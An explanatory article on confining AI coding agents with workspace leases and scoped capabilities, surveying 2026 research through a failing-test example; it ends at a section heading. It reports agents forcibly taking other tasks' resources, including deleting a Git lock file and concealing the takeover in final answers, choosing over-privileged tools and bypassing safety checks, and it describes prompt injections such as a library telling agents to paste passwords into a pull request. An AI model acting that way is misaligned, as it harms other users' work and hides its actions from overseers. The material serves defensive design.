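# Workspace Leases and Scoped Capabilities for AI Agents

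## What workspace leases and scoped capabilities are

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, such as reading files, running commands or calling web services. Workspace leases and scoped capabilities are two ways of limiting such an agent. A workspace lease is a time-limited, renewable claim by one task on a workspace, which is the files, processes, network routes and other local resources set aside for that task. The lease is usually exclusive, so two agents can't work in the same workspace at once. A scoped capability is an unforgeable reference or token that permits stated operations on a stated resource under stated conditions, for example pushing commits to one branch of one repository until five o'clock. The literature on capabilities goes back to the 1960s. "Workspace lease" is not a standardised term, and people who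 build agents use "lease" on its own for several different things.

### From a request to an action

Suppose a company keeps its code in 50 repositories. A test fails in the "payments" repository, and a developer asks an agent to fix the failure and open a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it is merged into the main code). The agent needs one checkout (a working copy of the repository), the test runner, one package registry to download libraries from, one branch to push its commits to, and one pull request. It must not read the other repositories, merge, deploy or reach the production database.

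Most of those operations are not in the developer's request. The agent chooses them as it works, in a loop. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a proposed tool call, such as running the test suite. The harness executes or refuses the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then proposes opening the file named in the error message, changing a line, running the test again, and so on until it proposes no more calls.

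*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with conventional distributed systems, where programmers fix the pattern of calls in code. An agent chooses its calls as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with other content it has encountered. Different routes to the same goal can therefore involve different resources. In the payments case, the agent could read the test log in place or send it to a hosted log-analysis service. Either might lead to the same fix, but the second gives the log to another company.

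An agent may be able to do things it is not permitted to do. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, distinguish competence (what the agent can infer or plan), affordance (which actions the harness lets it express) and authority (which effects the surrounding system will permit). *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker but whose rules forbid placing one. Without such rules, an agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the credentials and tools it can reach.

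Much of that reach comes by default. If the developer starts the agent from her own terminal, its commands run under her account, with the key to all 50 repositories. The agent may also get a saved database password, even though nobody decided that it needed the database to fix a test. Access that a program has because of the account or environment it runs in, without naming it in each request, is called ambient authority.

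### Why an instruction is not a limit

Suppose the payments tests take their database address from a configuration file, and in this checkout the file points at production. An agent that runs the suite's clean-up routine then deletes live records, even though it understood the request. An attacker can cause the same kind of damage deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that steers it towards actions its user did not ask for. For example, a library from the package registry might contain instructions for coding agents to paste their environment variables, including passwords, into the pull request "for diagnostics". As Zhang and Zhang point out, tools turn both model errors and prompt injections into consequential external actions. An agent with no route to the production database cannot damage it in either case.

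Limits written into the prompt, such as "do not open other repositories" or "do not deploy", affect which calls the model proposes, but they don't block a call it proposes anyway. The harness will still run the command, and the server will still accept the developer's key.

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue that agents interpret instructions loosely, and restrictions most loosely. They advise giving an agent no permission to spend if it should only check a bank balance. The developer of polymatx's *dibs* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding agents, similarly warns in its documentation that adherence to a protocol degrades when it depends on a model remembering instructions. Both claims are based on experience, not experiments. How often a given model strays would have to be measured, and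 a better model may stray less, but the argument holds even if the rate is low. A model that obeyed 999 times in 1,000 would still leave the database password in reach on the remaining run, and an attacker can inject text more than once.

Instructions are still useful. Bucci and colleagues call a thorough system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) a good start, and an agent that knows it cannot merge will waste less time trying. But the limit itself has to be applied by an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can stop an action before it takes effect.

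### The access matrix

An enforcement point needs something to check requests against. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the model that most later descriptions of access control build on. It has a set of objects, which are the things to protect, and a set of domains, which are the contexts in which programs run and which differ in what they may do. A matrix $A$ has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and the cell $A_{i,j}$ lists the kinds of access that domain $i$ has to object $j$. For the payments case, a small corner of the matrix might look like this:

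| | Payments repository | Package registry | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's task** | read, push to one branch, open one pull request | download | none |
| **Developer** | read, push, merge | download | read |
| **Release service** | read | download, publish | read, write |

Each column of the matrix is an access-control list. In the production database's column, the developer can read, the release service can read and write, and nobody else has access. A row lists one holder's capabilities, so the row for the agent's task contains some rights over the payments repository and one over the registry. Lampson split the matrix up because most of its cells are empty and storing it whole is wasteful. If the columns were all 50 repositories, the registry and the database, the agent's row would have 52 cells, with only two filled. Organisations often fill in rows in bulk using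 roles, which are named sets of permissions that an administrator assigns to users or agents.

The row and the column contain the same information, but servers that use them handle requests differently. A server with an access-control list identifies the caller and looks up their permissions. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the server treats it as the developer and applies the second row of the table instead of the first. A server that works with capabilities checks the capability sent with the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object it names. An agent that holds only the tickets in the first row cannot merge, whoever started it. That protection is lost if the developer's own credentials are available in the same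 environment.

The difference also shows in a fault called the confused deputy. In Bucci and colleagues' example, a compiling service runs with Bob's identity and takes a source file and an output location as arguments. Alice may read Bob's log file but not write to it. She calls the service and names the log as the output, and the service uses Bob's permissions to overwrite the billing records in it. A coding agent that reads text written by strangers and acts with its user's credentials is in much the same position as that compiler. With capabilities, Alice would have to pass the service a ticket for writing to the log, which she doesn't have. This remedy works only if the ticket identifies the specific resource. If one ticket covers many resources, the caller must again name the resource separately from the permission, and the fault returns.

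### Where the ideas come from

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes its capabilities from Dennis and Van Horn, who described them in 1966 for computers that ran many people's programs at once. In their scheme each computation worked from a list of capabilities. An entry pointed to some object, such as a segment of memory, and stated the permitted uses, such as reading without writing. The 2026 framework carries this over to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. It writes a capability as

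$$c = (t, \mathit{params}, \mathit{scope}, \mathit{ttl}, \sigma_c)$$

where $t$ is the tool, $\mathit{params}$ the allowed parameters, $\mathit{scope}$ the type of operation (read, write or execute), $\mathit{ttl}$ the time to live, and $\sigma_c$ a cryptographic signature that ties the capability to whoever issued it. Before each call a checking layer verifies that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments fall within the allowed ones, that the operation is of the right type and that the time has not run out. For the payments task, one such capability would name the push tool, allow only the payments repository and one branch, permit writing, and lapse after perhaps an hour.

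Other designs add fields. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes fields for whether the holder may delegate the capability and what approval it requires; *AgentCap* (2026) ties the token to a session and a maximum number of calls. In many of these schemes, a holder may make a weaker capability from a stronger one but not the reverse, a rule usually called attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to time as well, so a delegated capability cannot outlast the one it came from.

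Saltzer and Schroeder supplied the standard principles for how much authority to grant and when to check it. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Stored results of earlier checks are therefore suspect, and the system must update them if authority changes. A harness violates this principle if it allows a push today because one was approved yesterday, without checking again.

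Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults matters just as much in the payments case. Under this principle, the agent has no access unless it is granted. Granting only the five things the agent needs therefore rules out the four things it must not do, so nobody has to keep a list of prohibitions complete as the company adds repositories and services.

Agents make both least privilege and complete mediation harder to apply. As Bucci and colleagues observe, conventional software specifies in advance how it will do its job. An administrator can therefore work out which privileges it needs. An agent decides how to do its job as it works, so the least set of privileges changes with its plan. Zhou and Zhang add that a single agent action can have effects across several tools and services. For example, running the test suite is one tool call, but the tests can open files and network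 connections themselves, so checking only the call is not complete mediation.

Leases came from a different problem. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) wanted computers on a network to keep local copies of files without working from stale ones. Their lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". For example, a workstation that fetches the typesetting program latex with a 10-second lease can run its own copy during that time without asking the file server. Anyone installing a new version of latex has to wait until each leaseholder approves or its lease expires. If a workstation has crashed, the wait still ends when its lease expires. This is the main advantage of a lease over a lock that lasts until its holder releases it. Using file traffic from their own system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a 10-second lease kept the server's load within 5 percent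 of what an unlimited lease would achieve.

Two features of the original leases are easy to overlook when applying the idea to agents. First, several workstations could hold a lease on the same file, so leases were not inherently exclusive. Second, the guarantee held through crashes and lost messages only if the machines followed the rules and kept reasonably accurate time. Gray and Cheriton did not design leases to protect against a participant that ignored them.

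### Two things called a lease

In work on agents, "lease" can mean a claim that keeps others off a resource or a grant of authority that expires. In *dibs*, several coding agents share a repository, and each claims the files it means to edit. In the project's demonstration, an agent called alice claims the authentication directory. When another agent, bob, asks for a file inside it, the tool refuses and shows who holds the claim, why, and how many minutes remain. Claims last 30 minutes by default, so a crashed agent cannot block the repository for long. In Marcus' *Source code for src.core.assignment_lease*, the lease covers a task assignment instead of files, and an agent gets one extension if its lease is about to expire while it still has merge conflicts to resolve.

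Several recent papers use "lease" to mean a grant of authority instead. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a "capability lease" fixes an operation, an object, the arguments, a budget and an expiry. In the paper's example, the agent gets a single-use lease to create one issue in a named repository. The "Step Lease" in *CreepScope* (2026) exposes a capability only for the step that needs it. It is a measuring device rather than a product, because it relies on the test's own record of what each step requires. "Expiring capability" is a clearer name for these grants, and it leaves "lease" free to mean a claim on a workspace.

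Leases and capabilities are easy to confuse because Gray and Cheriton's lease combined two functions. It delayed other clients' writes and gave its holder permission to use its own cached copy. The file server and caches enforced these functions together, but in agent systems they are separate.

If the payments agent holds an exclusive lease on its checkout, no other agent will edit those files. But the lease does not stop the payments agent from reading the other 49 repositories or deploying, if its account has permission to. The *dibs* tool, according to its developer, is not a security boundary against a process that deliberately bypasses it, and its checks let edits through if the tool itself fails to run. Forge is a tool that gives each task its own working directory. Its documentation, *Workspaces & worktrees*, says Forge rejects paths outside that directory for its own file operations,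 but the agent program can run shell commands anywhere. Confining the agent requires another mechanism, such as a sandbox, which is an execution environment that restricts a program's access to files, processes, devices and the network.

In the reverse case, two agents each hold a valid one-hour capability to push to the same branch of payments. Both are authorised, but either can spoil the other's work because neither capability excludes the other agent. Leases and capabilities also expire independently. An agent's lease on the checkout may expire and pass to a second agent while the first still has 40 minutes left on its permission to push. Or the permission may expire while the lease still protects the agent's unfinished edits from others.

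A designer who wants the lease and the capability to end together has to build that in. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) does this for agents that work on engineering systems by including a takeover condition in the grant of authority, along with the task, the permitted operations and the expiry. After a takeover, the agent must not keep its earlier write permission.

For the failing test, the lease covers the checkout and the processes that run the tests, which are all local to the task. The registry, the branch and the pull request are on servers that other people also use, so the agent needs capabilities to access them. Besides a capability to push to the branch, the agent may need a claim on it if a second agent is working on payments that afternoon.

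## Working out what the agent needs to touch

The list of permissions for the payments task is short because somebody worked out what the task involved. An agent that gets whatever its connector provides usually ends up with far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that reaches the code-hosting service GitHub through GitHub's own Model Context Protocol server. If the user signs in with a classic access token carrying the broad "repo" permission, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository open to that user. Parkinson and colleagues judge that it needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. The counts of 40 and 16 come from the documentation and tool definitions for version 1.11.0 of the server, which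 GitHub released on 25 August 2026.

To cut 40 tools down to two, someone has to list the resources, split each into operations, and mark the operations the task requires. They must then set the ceiling, which is the most authority the task may ever hold.

### From resources to required operations

The list of resources should cover what the task needs and what the agent can already reach from where it will run. In the payments case, the request identifies the repository, and the test suite shows that the task also needs the package registry. The agent can already reach the other 49 repositories, the saved database password and the production address in the configuration file. These are easy to miss when reading the request, and somebody has to remove the agent's access to them.

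Add-ons belong on the list too. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and found that 6,590, just under 10 percent, could act beyond what the user's task required. The count is approximate because the analysis was automated.

The next step is to split each resource into operations. Access to the "payments" repository could mean reading, pushing, opening a pull request, merging, changing settings or deleting the repository. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives two rules for this. The first is to separate reading from writing wherever the security risks differ, since reading mainly risks leaks, while writing can leave lasting changes or let the agent impersonate someone. The second is to match each permission to a credential that somebody can issue. Noyan rejected a permission called "internal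 search" because no single credential would grant it.

A permission that names only an operation is often still too broad. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes this criticism of OAuth, the protocol that many services use to let an application act on a user's account. An OAuth scope covers a type of action, such as initiating a transfer, but not the amount or the recipient. In the payments case, a permission to "push" would be too broad, because the task needs only "push to this branch of this repository". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a designer should limit how much data a tool returns to the model and what authority a sub-agent receives. If the test log contains customer names, the log tool could return only the lines about the failure.

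An operation is required if the task fails without it. The difficult cases are operations that might turn out to be necessary. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, because finding out how to do a task may require less access than doing it. The payments agent could start with permission to read the repository and run the tests. Its ceiling would include permission to push to the branch, but it wouldn't receive that permission until it had a fix to push.

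### The task template and the ceiling

In August 2026, Cloudflare, a network and security vendor, published a proposal for calculating the ceiling. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* supports it with a worked example but no measurements. The calculation starts from a task template, which a person or an authorised system writes once for each kind of task. One example is "Reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel." Every run of that task uses the same template, so the number of policies grows with the number of kinds of task, not the number of runs.

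When a run starts, an access engine outside the model intersects the template with the authority of whoever requested the task and the authority of the agent service. It then applies the rules of the resource owner and the organisation. If each of these is a set of permitted operations, the ceiling is

$$C = T \cap D \cap S \cap R$$

where $T$ is what the template allows, $D$ what the developer may do, $S$ what the agent service may do, and $R$ what the resource owners and the organisation allow. An operation has to be in all four sets. The agent may ask for less than $C$, but anything more needs a newly authorised task.

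Suppose the company has one template for every failing test, and it also lets agents rerun jobs on the shared build servers. The calculation for payments might look like this:

| Operation | Template | Developer | Agent service | Owners' rules | In the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payments, push to one branch, open one pull request | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Download from the package registry | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
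| Rerun a job on the build servers | yes | yes | yes | no | **no** |
| Read the other 49 repositories | no | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Merge into payments | no | yes | no | no | **no** |
| Read the production database | no | yes | no | no | **no** |

Only the template keeps the agent out of the other 49 repositories. If its author had written "read any repository" to save time, the intersection would have included all 50. The intersection can also be too narrow. The template allows the rerun on the build servers but their owner does not, so the agent has to run the tests in its own checkout. Before the task starts, someone should compare the ceiling with the list of required operations, because the agent can't finish if one is missing.

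The ceiling should also be set before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system called CapScope, in which the program hosting a coding agent turns a predicted scope into a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. An instruction hidden in a source file therefore can't influence the ceiling.

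A correct ceiling can still permit an attack. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent has ten minutes to fetch a settlement report, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary. Its ceiling also lets it open support cases with the payment processor, which some exceptions require. One ledger entry contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The ceiling permits this, and the attack fails only because a separate rule withdrew the support tool once the agent had fetched protected data.

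Templates also need correcting as evidence comes in. Silverlock proposes reviewing a permission for removal if many successful runs never used it, and considering an addition if the same refusal keeps appearing in failed runs. A person should decide in both cases, because an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to later tasks.

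### Where the scope comes from

Handwritten templates suit recurring tasks, but the people who write them leave things out. Noyan wrote permission limits for the six departments of a fictional company, then had a language model generate 600 plausible work requests without seeing the list of permissions. A second pass labelled each request with the permissions it needed. In 46 instances, a request needed a permission outside its department's limit. For example, three departments that routinely received outside email had no permission to read it. Noyan widened some limits and ruled out some workflows, and a regenerated set of requests produced three violations. The company and its requests were synthetic, but an organisation could test its own templates the same way before using them.

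An alternative is to derive the scope from the agent's plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) groups a service's tools by the OAuth scopes that allow them, and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. The agent submits its plan, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. MiniScope asks the user to approve any permission they haven't already granted, then checks each call against the approved set.

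Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's optimiser with language models asked to choose the least permission themselves, using synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Proprietary models reached 70 to 83 percent optimality, and open-source models reached 20 to 34 percent. These figures don't separate granting too much from granting too little. They also cover only the language models; MiniScope's answer is optimal by construction for the plan and scopes it receives. The optimiser found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. But MiniScope doesn't stop extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent with permission to send one email could send others. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on the type of user.

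Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a separate language model to write the policy from the user's request and information that the developer has marked as trusted. If a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow sending only from her account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It would forbid deletion. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy, so text in an email can't create an exception.

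Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on only 20 file and email tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The two-task drop from no policy to Conseca suggests that Conseca sometimes granted too few permissions. In some cases, it blocked harmless steps such as creating an empty file, and the agent failed to find another way.

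The evidence on over-granting comes from one planted email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the agent's job was to carry out instructions in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian don't report how often Conseca's policies were too broad or too narrow.

Conseca's reliance on trusted information also limits it. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy model can't read the email and has to guess what it requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the policy model is safe, and that a hijacked agent could combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. *Beyond OAuth*, which also derives limits from the wording of the task, reports much better results. Its system allowed every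 legitimate task and blocked every attack on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with prompt injections. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can request too much.

Noyan's own proposal, Dynamic Capability Scoping, uses a classifier to predict which of 15 permissions a request needs. The agent's role sets the maximum it can be granted, and fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as permission to both read the database and send external email. Even if an attacker fools the classifier, the agent can't exceed its role's limit or hold a forbidden combination.

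Noyan has not yet trained the classifier. The published error rates are for the language model that labelled the training data, measured against one person's labels for 60 requests. The model's over-granting rate was 1.3 percent and its under-granting rate was 8.1 percent. After the same person reviewed the disagreements and attributed half to human error, the rates fell to 0.2 and 4.4 percent. Even then, the full set of permissions was right for only 85 percent of requests, and one missing permission can be enough to stop a task. The design also predicts permissions from the first request alone, so an agent that reads a bug report and discovers that it needs the code would already be outside its scope.

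*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that restricts which tools an agent is told it has. AgentWarden sorts each session into one of six task types and rewrites the agent's instruction file to list only the tools for that type. For document summarising, the file lists four tools instead of 15. Leaving a tool off the list does not by itself block its use, so AgentWarden also puts the missing tools on a deny list that the agent's software enforces.

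In a 100-task test, agents without AgentWarden had an average of 13.0 tools available and called about one. The full system, which uses a learned policy, cut the average to 4.5. A version with handwritten rules instead cut it to 5.8, so most of the reduction didn't depend on learning. The learned policy failed badly in later testing, when it allowed only a memory-search tool for every type of task. Its training had rewarded a high ratio of tools used to tools offered, which a system can achieve by offering too few. Sidik and Rokach had the system fall back on the handwritten rules when this happened.

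Removing tools only slightly lowered the success rate of 949 AgentDojo injection attacks, from 90.3 to 88.9 percent. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the results of tool calls, while AgentWarden controls the calls themselves. The attacker may also want to use a tool that the task needs, in which case only limits on the tool's arguments would help.

None of these evaluations measures both over-granting and under-granting for a complete system on real users' requests. For recurring tasks, a handwritten template is the safer starting point because someone can read and correct it. A model's prediction is more useful for narrowing the template's scope, where a mistake can interrupt the work but can't give the agent more access than the template allows.

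### Why the least authority depends on the plan

A plan can need every permission it receives and still be a poor choice. Zhou and Zhang express the alternative as a search for a plan that fits the authority already available:

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve it to an acceptable quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ is the set of permissions available under the current grant.

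Suppose the payments test fails only on certain kinds of customer record. In plan $\pi_1$, the agent generates artificial records that trigger the failure. It needs permission to read the repository, download packages, push to its branch and open the pull request, all of which are in $G$. In plan $\pi_2$, it copies recent records from the production database, so $A(\pi_2)$ contains everything in $A(\pi_1)$ plus permission to read the database. That permission is not in $G$, so $\pi_2$ fails the condition.

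If the agent submitted only $\pi_2$ to MiniScope, the optimiser would correctly find that the plan needs database access and prompt the developer to approve it. But the developer wouldn't learn that $\pi_1$ existed. Approving the smallest set of permissions for a plan makes sense only after someone has looked for a plan that needs less access.

If artificial records can't reproduce the failure, $\pi_1$ isn't good enough and drops out of $\Pi_q(g)$. When no remaining plan fits, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system propose a specific change to the grant, negotiate a reduced outcome or ask for clarification. Here, the developer might accept a diagnosis without a fix as the reduced outcome.

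Sometimes there is no single least set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies cases in which two sets are each sufficient and neither contains the other. To find out how a shared billing library changed, the payments agent might read that library's private repository or send a query to an outside code-search service. The first plan exposes more code to the agent, and the second discloses information to another company. An optimiser can choose between them only if each has been assigned a cost, so the company has to decide which exposure it minds more. MiniScope uses such a cost model, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique.

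### What agents choose when a lesser tool would do

Extra permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient. The researchers also made calls to these tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

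Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9 percent, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. The rates count both agents that chose a powerful tool immediately and agents that switched to one after a failure. GPT-5.2 mostly switched after errors. It started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one after trying one lesser tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Across most models, the most common excesses were taking administrator-level authority and bypassing safety checks, so tools that allow either are good candidates to remove first.

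Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Stating each tool's privilege in its description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the label mainly delayed the switch to a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried the lower-privilege ones. In the best result, which combined labels with an instruction to use the least privilege, agents completed 51.1 percent of scenarios without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8 percent.

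Labels are therefore worth adding, but the model still chooses which tools to use. Excluding the more powerful tools from the ceiling removes that choice, so the designer has to know that the remaining tools are enough. Yang and colleagues guaranteed this when they built their scenarios. For a real task, the evidence has to come from trial runs and from records of which refusals made the work fail.

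## Leasing a workspace to one task

Limiting an agent's permissions to what its task needs doesn't settle what happens when two tasks need the same resource. Suppose the payments tests start a temporary database on a fixed network port, but another agent's test database is already using that port. The payments agent has permission to stop processes because it has to stop its own. It could wait, choose another port or report the problem, but it could also kill the other agent's database so that its own tests can run.

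### What agents do when a resource is taken

In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 268 conflicts in which an agent received a request that needed a resource another task was already using. The 55 types of resource included locks, ports, disk space and GPU memory. Twenty cases came from everyday planning, such as booking a meeting room that somebody else had reserved. The researchers kept a case only if the requested task worked with the resource free, ran into trouble while the first task was using it, and worked again afterwards. They ran the models in the coding harnesses Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

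In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed the request and the earlier task stopped working, which Xie and colleagues call destructive preemption. The rate ranged from 25.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 percent for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. Conflicts over explicit leases and locks had the highest rate of the five categories, at 54.5 percent. A lease or lock is weak protection if the agent can delete it. In one run, Git reported that another process held its lock, and the agent deleted the lock file and took over.

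Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, and deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5 percent of those. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing processes lowered the preemption rate by only about 6 percentage points, to 38.2 percent. Permitting them to stop local processes raised it by about the same amount. In 31.9 percent of successful deliberate takeovers, the agent's final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

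These figures don't show how often agents damage each other's work in practice, because every case contained a conflict, the agents had enough privilege to end the other task, and most cases ran only once per setting. A model assigned the labels for deliberate interference and concealment, although a manual check of 50 cases for each label found them 98 and 100 percent accurate, respectively. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) describes a separate Anthropic test in which three agents with deliberately conflicting tasks disabled one another's accounts and ended one another's processes.

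A lease can prevent some of these conflicts by giving each task its own workspace. When tasks have to share a resource, the lease records which task holds it, so software outside the model can stop another task from taking it over.

### The lease record and its life

The harness, not the model, should request the lease, so that a task can't start without one. For the payments task, it might request exclusive use of a checkout for 30 minutes. A lease manager, the program that tracks leases, checks for a conflicting lease and records the new one in a single step. If these were separate steps, two requests could both find the workspace free.

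*dibs* briefly locks its own records while it checks, and it errs towards refusal, so it may treat two file patterns as overlapping even if no file matches both. OpenIntent's *Leasing & Concurrency*, the guide to a protocol for coordinating agents, describes a server that returns a conflict error if another agent already holds the requested scope. An agent can also ask to be notified when the lease becomes available.

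There is no standard lease record. OpenIntent's leases have a scope, a holder, a status and an expiry, and *dibs* also stores a reason. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds the attempt number, the starting version of the code and a number for each change of owner. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeaseGuard*, add a health check and a rule for overriding the holder. Together, these give the payments task a record like this:

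| Field | Payments example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | machine and full path of the checkout | recognise the same directory under another name |
| Task and attempt | fix failing test, attempt 2 | tell a retry from the attempt it replaces |
| Holder | identity verified outside the model | decide who may renew or return the lease |
| Mode | exclusive | decide whether another task may share |
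| Reason | "repair currency rounding test" | tell people and other agents why it is taken |
| Start and expiry | 10:00 to 10:30 | free the claim after a crash |
| State | active | show whether the claim still counts |
| Fencing token | 33 | reject late writes from an earlier holder |
| Starting point | commit and environment version | rebuild or compare the workspace |
| Health check | does the test process respond? | tell a crashed holder from a slow one |
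| Override | approval from the repository's owner | control deliberate takeovers |

After allocating the workspace, the lease manager prepares it by checking out the right commit, installing the dependencies and starting any services the tests need. The agent starts only after this setup succeeds. The harness renews the lease while the agent runs.

An exclusive lease suits the checkout, because the agent will edit it. Several tasks can share a lease on a store of downloaded packages if they only read from it. A second task that needs a checkout can usually have its own copy, but a laboratory instrument can't be copied. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes exclusive reservations for instruments, whose operations can take hours and use up irreplaceable samples, so the next agent has to queue. Zhu, Gao and colleagues have not yet tested the protocol in practice.

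When the work is finished, the harness returns the lease, and this step can also trigger other actions. In chussenot's *pact*, a tool for coordinating coding agents, releasing a lease automatically sends the changes to any agent that subscribed to those files. The developer had first asked agents to announce important changes themselves, but under one version of that instruction, 28 agents sent only four messages across three runs. In the same runs, the agents carried out the release command 31 times out of 31.

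Returning the lease ends the claim, but it doesn't make the workspace ready for reuse. OpenIntent's four states (active, released, expired and revoked) describe only the claim. The lease manager must also track whether the workspace is being prepared, in use, being cleaned or free. Otherwise, it could give the payments checkout to a new task while the previous agent's test server is still running.

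### Choosing a workspace

A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to an existing repository. It has its own files and checked-out commit but shares the repository's history and most of its settings. A separate copy duplicates the repository too. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and processes, and a virtual machine runs its own operating system.

| Workspace | Separate for each task | Still shared |
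|---|---|---|
| **Git worktree** | working files, checked-out commit | repository data and hooks, user account, ports |
| **Separate copy** | working files, repository data and hooks | user account, ports |
| **Container** | file system, processes, usually ports | host's operating-system kernel, any attached directories |
| **Virtual machine** | operating system, processes, files, ports | hardware, any attached directories |

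A worktree is quick to create and takes little space, so it is a reasonable way to stop several trusted agents from overwriting one another's files. *car-multi*, part of a toolkit for running groups of agents, can create a plain directory or a worktree for each agent and then pass the directory's path to the program that runs the agent's tools. Its source code calls staying within that path a "cooperative contract", because *car-multi* doesn't run the tools itself.

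A directory doesn't enforce that contract. As with Forge's task directories, an agent that runs under the developer's account can still reach her other files. Two worktrees also don't prevent conflicts over resources other than files, so if both test suites use port 5432, they still collide.

Agents with separate directories still need leases, because two agents can be assigned the same path. *car-multi* derives each directory's name from the agent's name and replaces unusual characters with hyphens, so "a/b" and "a-b" both become "a-b". In worktree mode, it also removes anything at that path before creating a new worktree, so creating the second agent's worktree would delete the first agent's uncommitted work. The removal is meant to clean up after crashes, but without a lease record the code has no way to distinguish an abandoned worktree from one in use.

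Separate workspaces can also hide conflicts until the changes are merged. Jarmak describes a case where six tasks looked independent until a check found that four of them touched the same file and its test. Three ran in parallel and the other three one at a time. Jarmak didn't keep the logs, so this is an illustration rather than evidence of how often it happens. Agents can also conflict without editing the same file, for example if one changes a function's arguments while another writes new calls to it.

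A container is a better starting point when the agent reads text from strangers or the tests need their own ports, as long as the developer's home directory isn't attached to it. How well containers and virtual machines resist a deliberate escape is a separate matter from preventing collisions. A worktree is awkward to put in a container because Git also needs the repository's shared directory. If the agent can write to that directory, it can change the hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) for every other worktree. A separate copy of the repository inside the container avoids this problem.

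### Advisory and enforced leases

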